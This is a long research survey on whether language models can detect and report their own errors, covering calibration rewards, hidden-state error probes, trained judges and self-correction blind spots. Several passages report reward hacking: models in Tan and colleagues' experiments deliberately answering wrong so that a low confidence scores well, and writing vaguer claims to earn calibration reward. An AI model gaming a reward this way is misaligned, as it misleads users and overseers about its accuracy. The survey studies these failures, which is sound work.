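Researchers can derive error labels for code from tests. Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for 1,775 problems and ran them against hidden tests. When a program failed, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, tried to repair it while changing as little as possible. Gros and Devanbu kept the smallest repair that passed the tests and labelled the tokens it changed as wrong. They counted a line as wrong if it contained a wrong token. In one program, the only error was a ">=" on the third line, so only that line counted as wrong.

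Most repairs were much larger. The models' repairs to GPT-4o's programs changed 39 percent of the tokens on average. When no model could repair a program, Gros and Devanbu compared it with a reference solution if one was available, and these comparisons marked 65 percent of the tokens as wrong. Many of the labels therefore show that a program needed substantial rewriting, rather than where a particular mistake was.

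They compared four ways of assigning confidence:

- The token probability of a line was the lowest probability of any token in it.
- For repeated sampling, the model wrote five more programs, and each token's confidence was the share of them that kept it.
- For self-reflection, the model read its finished program and stated a probability for every line.
- Probes used the hidden states of a Qwen model with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters as it processed the program.

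The table gives skill scores after rescaling.

| Method | GPT-4o's code: AUROC by line | Skill by line | Skill by token | Qwen's code: AUROC by line | Skill by line | Skill by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Self-reflection | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
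| Probe, 0.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Probe, 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The best-known result is the skill score of about 0.2 on GPT-4o's code. A small Qwen model read the finished program, and probes predicted the errors from that model's hidden states. This shows that the text contains clues to its errors that another model can detect. It isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because the probes never had access to GPT-4o's hidden states.

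Only the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model, applied to Qwen's code, used the hidden states of the model that wrote the program. Its skill score by line was 0.33, compared with 0.31 for the probe on a much smaller model from the same family, so using the hidden states of the model that wrote the code gave little advantage over using those of a weaker model that didn't.

Self-reflection is the most direct test of what a model can state about its own code. Before rescaling, its skill scores by line were −0.18 for GPT-4o and −0.72 for Qwen, so assigning the average to every line would have been more accurate. Rescaling helped because the order of the lines was still informative. The method also worked much better on short exercises than on realistic code. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.94 on one set of exercises, where only 24 faulty programs had labels, and 0.63 on functions from popular software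 projects.

Self-reflection scored much higher than the confidence in Theron's experiment, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Gros and Devanbu pooled the lines of all programs, and about 60 percent of GPT-4o's programs in the test contained no error, so recognising the faulty programs would raise the AUROC even without locating the errors in them. Self-reflection may also have scored higher because the model was reading a finished program instead of rating each step as it wrote it.

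Differences between the problem collections may also have helped the probes. When Gros and Devanbu trained the smaller probe on three collections and tested it on GPT-4o's code from the fourth, its line-level skill score was between 0.00 and 0.08, even after rescaling. Part of the original score of 0.19 may have come from recognising the type of problem, since some types had many more errors than others. The probe may also have learned signs of error that don't carry over to unfamiliar code.

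### Training confidence into every sentence

If models state confidence badly when asked, training might teach them to do it better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a factual answer. A fact-checking model compared each sentence with web pages and gave it a truth score f between 0 and 1. With the confidence c on the same scale, the core of the reward was

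f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

For a given sentence, a model maximises its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. If the sentence has probability p of being true and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). The slope with respect to c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero when c equals p. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) gives this proof and used the same kind of reward for short answers.

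In one version of the training, Llama wrote several answers to each question and learned from those with higher rewards. In another, it learned to prefer correct confidence scores over random ones attached to the same sentences. Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on answers the models wrote and on fixed answers, for which the models supplied only the scores.

With the first version, the Brier score on fixed biographies fell from 0.209 to 0.085, and the rank correlation between confidence and truth rose from 0.01 to 0.65. A rank correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means their orders match perfectly.

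In a sample answer about stiff person syndrome, a neurological disorder, a trained model gave a 2 to the false statement that doctors treat it with antibiotics and a 9 to a correct statement about its treatment. In another answer, about the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, the model gave an 8 to the false claim that the ruling made a panel of scientific advisers responsible for evaluating expert evidence. It gave a 10 to the last sentence of that answer, which correctly assigned that role to the trial judge.

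The correlations pool sentences from answers about many subjects, so a model can raise its correlation partly by knowing which subjects it knows little about. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this matters. When they hid the scores of earlier sentences, the correlation on a set of varied topics fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They think the earlier scores help the model concentrate on the current sentence. But those scores also indicate how well the model knows the subject, and a model could carry that impression from one sentence to the next.

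### Writing sentences that are easy to rate

The proof that honest confidence ratings maximize expected reward applies to a fixed sentence, but a model that writes its own text also determines which sentences it rates. Under the logarithmic reward alone, it earns as much for obviously false statements as for obviously true ones, and least for statements it is uncertain about. The squared penalty that Damani and colleagues had to correct has the same problem.

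Suppose the model assigns a 60 percent probability to the subject of a biography having been born in 1912. If it writes "born in 1912" and states 60 percent confidence, its expected reward is −0.67. If it writes "born in the early twentieth century", which it considers 98 percent likely, and states that confidence, its expected reward is −0.10. The stated confidence matches the model's probability in both cases, but the reader learns less from the second statement.

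Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call it confidence reward hacking when a model gives a wrong answer on purpose so that a low confidence will be accurate. To prevent this, they require that an honest model's expected reward always rise with its chance of being right. Neither the logarithmic reward nor the Brier score meets this condition by itself. In their experiments, models trained with rewards that didn't meet it deliberately answered some questions wrong.

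A logarithmic penalty can still be part of a safe reward. One proposed scheme gives a reward of c, the stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model that honestly states its probability p of being right then expects a reward of p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong, about 0.15 for one with an even chance of being right, and 1 for one that is certainly right.

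Zhang and colleagues added a small bonus for true sentences, but their published reward code doesn't meet the condition. A true sentence with full confidence scores about 33.1 points, and a false one with a confidence of 0 scores 31.6. A sentence with an even chance of being true and a confidence of 5 scores 27.7 on average, less than the false one. Other parts of the training discouraged nonsense, including a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour.

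Zhang and colleagues also checked whether Llama had started to game the reward. Its answers averaged 134 words before training and 131 after, their average truth score went from 0.72 to 0.73, and the variety of sentences and vocabulary hardly changed. These checks would probably catch padding or widespread nonsense, but they could miss a shift from exact dates to vague periods because they did not include a count of the specific facts in the answers.

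The fixed answers are better evidence that the improvement was real, because Llama could not choose easier sentences there. Its Brier score on varied topics was 0.057 on the fixed answers, slightly better than the 0.060 on its own text. Easy sentences therefore can't explain most of the gain in calibration, though they may still have made some answers less informative.

A reward that favours likelier statements would not prevent vague text, since "born in the early twentieth century" is likelier to be true than "born in 1912". A vague reply can be marked wrong when a question has one correct answer, but a biography has no fixed list of claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* therefore checks that each claim is relevant to the request, since a model could otherwise be rewarded for true but irrelevant statements. It also trains the model first to give better confidence scores for unchanged claims,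 and then to write truer claims without further training of the scores. When the researchers combined both goals in one reward, the model drifted toward high confidence in everything.

Even with these precautions, more accurate text did not always come with better self-assessment. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7 to 65.9 percent, but the model's confidence was no better at separating correct claims from wrong ones (AUROC went from 0.69 to 0.68), and the calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. On a set of varied factual requests, AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.67.

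## Probes that read errors from internal states

A model's stated confidence depends on how well the model has learned to describe itself. A probe avoids this by using the model's hidden states as evidence. It can score each token as the model writes, with almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the hidden states, which most users of commercial models don't have.

### How to train an error probe

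Obeso and colleagues began with prompts that invite specific details, such as requests for biographies, accounts of court cases and research summaries with references. Models answered the prompts, and Claude labelled the names, dates and other entities in the answers, with the error rates described earlier. The researchers then ran the labelled text through the model they wanted to probe and collected one hidden state per token from a layer about 95 percent of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

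The probe gives token i the suspicion score

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the token's hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w · hᵢ multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 3, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and b were −0.2. Then w · hᵢ + b would be 1 − 1 + 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, and the score would be σ(2.2), or 0.90. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe does the same with 4,096 numbers.

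Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is large when the scores disagree with the labels. The standard loss is −ln p for a wrong token and −ln(1 − p) for a correct one. This loss works badly when a span like "born in 2002" is labelled wrong, because it penalises low scores on "born" and "in" even though only "02" may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second loss that depends only on the highest score in the span. The table compares the two losses for a span labelled wrong.

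| Scores for "born", "in", "20", "02" | Loss summed over tokens | Loss on the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 | 8.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.69 |

The summed loss is lower for the second set of scores, which gives every token a moderate score. The loss on the highest score is lower for the first set, which singles out "02", because a wrong span needs only one high-scoring token. In a correct span, every token has to score low, because a single high score is penalised. If 2002 were the right year, the first set would have a loss of −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.30.

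The full loss combines the two:

loss = (1 − ω) · token loss + ω · span loss

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token loss gives a steadier training signal at the start, and the span loss later makes the probe rely more on the most informative token. At test time, the span's score is again the highest score among its tokens.

In a second version, the researchers also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers below the probe. Unlike a linear probe alone, adapters alter the hidden states, which makes errors easier to detect.

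### Results on long and short answers

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The probes had no training examples from the medical or mathematics test sets.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
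| Mathematics solutions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At a false positive rate of 10 percent on the long factual answers, the probe with adapters found 72 percent of the wrong entities, the linear probe 65 percent, semantic entropy 39 percent, and token entropy 30 percent. If 100 of 1,000 entities were wrong, the probe with adapters would find 72 of them and wrongly flag 90 correct ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be right.

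Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to decide when a model should decline to answer. Llama-3.3-70B answered hard factual questions, and the software replaced its answer with an admission of ignorance as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The share of questions the model attempted fell from 76 to 19 percent, and the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 28 to 50 percent. Wrong answers fell from 55 to 9 percent of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 21 to 10 percent. The researchers consider this trade-off too severe for practical use.

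The trivia scores come from a relatively easy test, which left out borderline cases by including only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. Probes also did not always do better on this test. For Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92.

Each mathematics solution was given the highest score of any of its tokens and labeled only by whether its final answer was right, so these scores do not measure how well the probe locates errors. A long solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token, and models may write longer solutions to harder problems, so length could explain part of the result.

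Most earlier research on probes used short answers, and probes trained on short answers do not transfer well to long ones. When Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe on trivia alone, its AUROC on long answers stayed about 0.10 below that of a probe trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they added. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones.

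### Asking the model instead

The researchers also asked each model, after it had finished an answer, whether a given sentence in it contained a hallucination (a plausible but false statement). AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Llama-3.3-70B did substantially better than Llama-3.1-8B.

The probe's access to labels can't fully explain the gap. It was trained on thousands of the labeller's verdicts and the model on none, but the models' scores improved only marginally when Obeso and colleagues used the same kind of labels to train them to answer the question, again with adapters. The timing also differs, since a probe reads the hidden states at the doubtful words, while the question comes after the answer is complete. Obeso and colleagues add that a better prompt, or training that included written reasoning, might have narrowed the gap.

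### Reading another model's text

A probe on one model can also find errors in another model's text. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of five models, using that model's own answers, then used it to score the other four models' answers. AUROC on those answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

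When Llama reads a biography that Mistral wrote, its hidden states don't record how Mistral chose the words. The probe must therefore be using the text and how Llama processes it.

False details may have recognisable signs whichever model writes them. For example, an exact page number in an obscure journal might look doubtful to any reader. Alternatively, the reading model may have learned the correct facts. If Mistral writes that someone was born in 1912 and Llama learned the date as 1921, Llama's hidden states may reflect the conflict.

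Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture features of factuality shared across models, which fits either explanation. Some of their results suggest that the probes draw on the reader's knowledge. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and every probe did worse on text by larger models. The researchers propose that a small model may not know enough to recognise a large model's true statements as true. However, the larger models also had larger adapters, and their errors may show fewer outward signs.

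Knowledge would also explain why a second model's hidden states helped Tan and colleagues detect repeated errors, since the second model may have known some of the facts that the first got wrong. If this explanation is right, probes should fail when a model has learned a falsehood thoroughly. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a result close to this prediction. The stronger the misleading correlations in a model's training data, the lower the AUROC of the detection methods, including internal probes.

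Both kinds of signal may exist within a single model. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) studied 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on factual questions. It blocked the flow of information from the question's key words and measured how a probe's predictions changed. It distinguishes a truth signal that depends on this flow from one that comes from the answer alone. An outside model that reads both the question and the answer could produce either signal. Comparing models on questions that only one of them can answer would be a better test.

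If a model's hidden states held extra information about its own errors, classifiers using them should detect those errors better than classifiers using another model's hidden states. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested this at the first token of each false span. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. On text by SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), classifiers using its own hidden states scored 0.36, and those using the hidden states of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) scored 0.47. Guessing would score 0.02.

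Gemma 2 is the more capable model, so Gupta and Buscaldi also tried a weaker reader, SmolLM2, on text by Mistral 7B. The best classifier on SmolLM2's hidden states scored 0.24, and the best on Mistral's own scored 0.22. With the simplest classifier, Mistral's states scored 0.17 and SmolLM2's scored 0.13. The test contained only 57 first tokens, and the researchers trained each classifier once, so differences this small could easily be chance. The experiment gives no sign of a large advantage for Mistral's own states, but it could have missed a modest one.

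### Arithmetic errors before they appear

A probe can also predict an error before the model writes it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 add three-digit numbers such as 327 + 471. They probed the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer, and focused on the first digit of the sum, where the model made most of its errors.

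One group of probes predicted the digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct digit. In the last layers, the best probes in each group were right more than 90 percent of the time, even though the model got half of these sums wrong. So when the two predictions disagreed, the model was probably about to make a mistake. Most detectors that compared the two predictions, or were trained directly to tell right answers from wrong ones, were more than 90 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

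A probe can unsurprisingly predict the model's own digit, because the model is about to compute its output from the same hidden state. Its ability to predict the correct digit is more interesting, but the probe might have found the two numbers in the hidden state and added them itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues tested probes at layer 5. These probes could recover each digit of the two numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but probes couldn't predict the sum well until much later layers. They conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the model fails to turn into the right output.

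This probe can't rely on signs of falsehood in the answer, because the answer doesn't exist yet. It could still rely partly on how hard the sum is, for example whether it involves carrying.

Without further training, the detectors also worked on the steps of addition-only word problems, with about 85 percent accuracy. Gemma wrote each step as an equation in a fixed format, which made the equals sign easy to find. In the correction experiment, the detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. The software then prompted the model to redo each flagged step, saying that it looked suspicious. The most successful wordings fixed 21 of the 178 errors (11.8 percent) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Since 89 percent of the flagged steps were wrong, the low repair rate reflects the model's difficulty with the sums more than mistakes in locating the errors.

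### Which token to read

In longer answers, how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* and found that the signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer itself. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city known for its harbour", a probe should read the hidden state at "Sydney" rather than at the end of the sentence.

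This is one reason to score a span by its highest token, since the informative token may be surrounded by others that carry little information. But *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) points out that the signal may not fall on the wrong words. If it appears on the next word or the full stop, a probe that scores only the marked span will miss it.

Orgad and colleagues also found that their probes transferred poorly between skills. A probe trained on one kind of task and tested on another rarely did better than a score computed from the model's output probabilities. If models had a single internal signal for falsehood, a probe that learned it from trivia should also detect it in other tasks. The poor transfer suggests that they have several signals, each tied to a type of task.

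The transfer to mathematics in Obeso and colleagues' experiments is weaker evidence against this than it seems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.845 on mathematics, while semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.852. The probe was clearly better only for the larger model.

### Probes and trained judges

Anyone with enough labels to train a probe could instead train a judge, a language model that reads the finished text and flags the errors. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on answers with labelled false spans. The hidden states of the models that wrote the answers were unavailable, so the probes used those of Qwen3-4B as it read the text. The scores below are calculated over individual characters. Overlap is the number of characters that are both flagged and labelled false, divided by the number that are flagged, labelled false,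 or both.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe result on Qwen3-4B | 0.760 | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained as a judge | 0.758 | 74.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, untrained judge | 0.638 | 72.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained judge | 0.500 | 0.0% | 3.7% |

The probes ranked the text as well as the trained judge did, but the judge located the start and end of errors more accurately. The F1 scores are less impressive than they seem, because about half of the characters appear to belong to marked spans, so flagging every character would give an F1 of about 68 percent.

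These probes had no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, which might have put them at a disadvantage. In another test by Parchiev and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote the answers and the probes used its hidden states. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.784 at telling which answers the source passage didn't support. Qwen3-4B trained as a judge reached 0.870, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.846 without that training. The test scored whole answers, so it doesn't show whether the writing model's states help to locate errors within an answer.

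Trained judges can also be very small. Min and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter detector on mathematics solutions, and it reached an F1 of 63.6 percent. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger that was not trained for the task, reached 55.1 percent. Like the probes that found errors in GPT-4o's code, the detector had no access to the hidden states of the model whose work it checked.

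### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to treating probe scores as evidence of self-knowledge is that the researcher chooses the layer, supplies thousands of labelled examples and fits the weights. A high score therefore shows that a trained probe can extract information about errors from the hidden states, but not that the model uses this information or could report it.

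One reply is that a linear probe is too simple to work out the truth by itself. It only computes a weighted sum, so it can't look up a birth date or check a proof, and whatever it finds must already be fairly explicit in the hidden states. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out that the probe combines explicit cues to something other than truth, such as the obscurity of a name. The argument is also much weaker for probes with adapters, which change the computation in every layer below the probe.

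Some evidence also suggests that models use related information. Obeso et al. cite studies by Ferrando et al. and Lindsey et al. that found patterns in the hidden states indicating whether a model recognises a name. These patterns help determine whether the model attempts an answer or declines. But recognising a name is different from detecting that a particular date in a biography is wrong.

Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 answers to each question. The probe could pick the right answer even on questions the model usually got wrong, so the hidden states contained useful information that the model's usual answer didn't reflect. But because the probe made the choice, the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have chosen correctly on its own. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a probe detected planted errors almost perfectly but hardly predicted whether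 they would make the final answer wrong.

The objection matters little to someone who only wants to find the mistakes in a biography, but it does matter for claims about what the model knows and for any plan to have the model report its own errors.

### What can inflate a probe's score

Obeso and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each common type of entity in Llama-3.1-8B's answers and found broadly similar scores. A probe that only flagged risky types of entity, such as dates, would have an AUROC of 0.5 among dates alone, because it wouldn't distinguish true dates from false ones. Entity type therefore can't explain much of their result.

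Topic is harder to rule out, because the test compares entities from different answers. A probe that gave high scores to everything in an obscure painter's biography would still do well when tested separately on dates, names and places.

The test set may also resemble the training set too closely. Many of the prompts came from a list of 1,000 narrow topics, with 20 questions on each. The researchers removed the test prompts from the training pool, but if they split the data by prompt rather than by topic, questions on the same topic could appear in both sets. Results were equally good on medical questions from another source, which makes this less worrying, although the same labeller judged those answers too.

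Earlier probes failed when researchers changed the kind of sentences they were tested on. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes one that seemed to recognise true sentences, but its accuracy fell to chance when researchers negated them. Another was designed to find a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false, but it detected whether a sentence contained a negation instead. Both would have kept their good scores if researchers had tested them only on sentences like those in training.

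Adapters have a different problem, which is that they change the model the probe is supposed to measure. The table shows how they changed Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's replies to the original's, and the last column is accuracy on a standard test of knowledge.

| Version | AUROC on long answers | Win rate | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
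| Adapters, as in the main results | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters with a penalty for changing the output | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The adapters used for the main results made the model noticeably worse. Obeso and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, which removed nearly all of the damage and barely lowered AUROC. But the hidden states still differ from the original model's, so even with the penalty, the results show what a slightly retrained copy can detect in the original's text.

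In some cases the retraining also changed what the model said about its errors. The original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name for a referee. After the researchers trained adapters with the probe at the last layer, the model still gave a wrong name but added that it couldn't confirm it. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that training a model to make its errors detectable can also make it more willing to express doubt. The measurement itself then produces that doubt, so it reveals little about the original model. A probe can stop being evidence once developers use its score as a training target, because the model may learn to improve the score without making fewer errors.

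## Errors a model can recognise but does not report

In the biography, the model didn't flag claim 17, which was wrong. It may have lacked the fact it needed to recognise the mistake, or it may have had that fact and not used it. We can't tell which from the missing flag alone. A different prompt might be enough if the model had the fact, but if it didn't, it needs a better source of information.

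The probes described earlier suggest that models sometimes contain information about errors that they do not report. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, probes detected planted errors almost perfectly, yet none of the four standard models expressed doubt in any of the 258 solutions it wrote. There would be better evidence that a model could have used such information if it corrected the same mistake in another situation.

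### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) shows each model the same error in two places. Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the error is the sentence "The answer is 3." In one condition, the software writes this sentence as the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the sentence is part of the user's message, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model stopped after the wrong answer in its own reply but corrected the user and explained that the answer is 2, so ignorance can't explain why it left the error in its own reply.

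The test has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 grade-school word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes from solutions that other models had written. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − A(own turn) / A(user's message)

Here A is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often in both conditions, and 1 if it never recovers from errors in its own turn. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7 percent of the errors in the user's message and 42.7 percent of those in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57 percent. Its blind spot was 33 and 34 percent on the other two sets, and the average across all three was 41.4 percent. Across 14 open-weight models that answer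 without extended reasoning, the average was 64.5 percent.

Because the measure is a ratio, a large blind spot doesn't always mean a lot of unused knowledge. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 18.1 percent of errors in the user's message and 2.0 percent of those in its own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 89 percent, but it failed to use its ability in only about 16 of every 100 problems.

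Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer.

| Place of the error | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Own turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |

"Wait" contains no information about the right answer, so the models must already have been able to find it. But the word suggests that something is wrong, and every text in the test contained an error, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. False alarms did considerable harm in Theron's experiment with low confidence figures.

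Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers used to train assistants, the typical answer contains no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent. More than 98 percent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model how to solve the test problems.

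Part of that reduction came from a lower score in the comparison condition. On the word problems, the trained model recovered from 36.3 percent of errors in its own turn, up from 1.9 percent, but its recovery from errors in the user's message fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent. Together, these rates give a blind spot of 35 percent. If recovery from errors in the user's message had stayed at 65.2 percent, the blind spot would have been 44 percent, still far below the original 97 percent.

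Reasoning models, which write long trains of thought before they answer, had small or negative blind spots. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also found that such models often voice doubt and recover when an experimenter tampers with their reasoning. But in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), reasoning models accurately identified unhelpful thoughts when asked about them, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning.

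Tsui also changed the hidden states of two models. The average difference between a model's hidden states in the two conditions gives a direction that represents where the error appears in the conversation. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along this direction, toward the condition with the error in the user's message, raised recovery on the word problems from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. A random shift of the same size left recovery at 1.9 percent.

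This shows that the error's place in the conversation affects whether the model corrects it, but not that the model treats its own work differently from other people's, because the model hadn't written the errors in either condition. Moving an error to the user's message also changes what the model would normally do next, since it would reply to a user's wrong statement but stop after a finished answer. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship.

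### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also took errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. The blind-spot formula is not informative here because Tsui selected only errors that the models had failed to correct in their own turn. It would give a blind spot of 100 percent even if a model corrected just one of them in the user's message.

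This low figure is better evidence about self-knowledge than the 64.5 percent, because in ordinary use a model has to flag its natural errors. Unlike "1 + 1 = 3", these often concern things the model doesn't know. If models usually recognised their own errors but didn't report them, presenting the errors as someone else's should have led to many more corrections.

Difficulty explains part of the contrast. Many of the natural errors came from olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench, and leaving out its two hardest problem sets raised the range there from 6–10 percent to 10–13 percent. The figures also measure recognition imprecisely, because a model may simply solve the problem on a second attempt, as in Li's experiment, and a model that spots the faulty step but can't solve the problem gets no credit. Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the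 knowledge to catch.

Models may also be more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in fresh conversations that didn't reveal which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the study found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

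*AudioProcessBench* reports a similar tendency when models judge individual steps. Four models, including two of the strongest judges, were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, while two were better. The two sets of reasoning contained different errors, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the errors were to find.

Tsui nevertheless argues that researchers need injected errors to find out why a model fails. When a model doesn't catch its own error in the user's message, it may lack the knowledge to correct it or may again have failed to use that knowledge. With an injected error, a researcher can first establish that the model can correct the mistake, then change only where it appears in the conversation. However, the 64.5 percent figure comes from a controlled experiment, so it doesn't estimate how often models in ordinary use overlook mistakes they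 could have corrected.

### Recovering is not locating

Tsui's test gives credit for a correct final answer, whether or not the model identifies the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case in which an experimenter inserted "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's reasoning. The mistake carried through to a conclusion of $20 at the end of the reasoning, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. Tsui's scoring would count this as a success, even though the wrong sum remains in the reasoning.

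To adapt the test to locating errors, researchers could present the same numbered solution in the model's own turn and in the user's message, and ask for the first wrong step each time. Samanta and colleagues already ask for this step number in their prompt. Some solutions would have to be correct, and the model would be allowed to answer "no error". The difference between the two conditions would measure how much the text's placement affects the model's ability to locate an error in it. Both conditions would explicitly ask the model to check the solution, so the difference couldn't arise merely because the model stopped writing. None of the studies discussed here has run this version.

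### A signal just after the answer

If a model has information about its errors that it doesn't report, researchers should be able to find that information in its hidden states before anyone asks it to check its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for it in the hidden state at the line break after a short answer. That state can depend only on the text up to that point, so it can reflect the question and the answer but not a later request to check them.

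The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma first gave an answer and its confidence in it. A new prompt then showed Gemma its answer and asked whether it was correct, and Gemma replied "Y" or "N". Finally, Gemma was shown this verdict and gave a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answer to 79.2 percent on the second. Gemma replied "Y" to 98 percent of its right answers, but also to 68 percent of its wrong ones.

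Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the line break, in layer 30 of 62, to predict what Gemma would do next. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of signals from Gemma's output. The combined score for all answers also uses whether the answer was correct. The combined score for revised answers uses how strongly Gemma favoured "Y" over "N".

| What is being predicted | Token probability | Stated confidence | Output signals combined | Probe |
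|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer becomes right, wrong answers only | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

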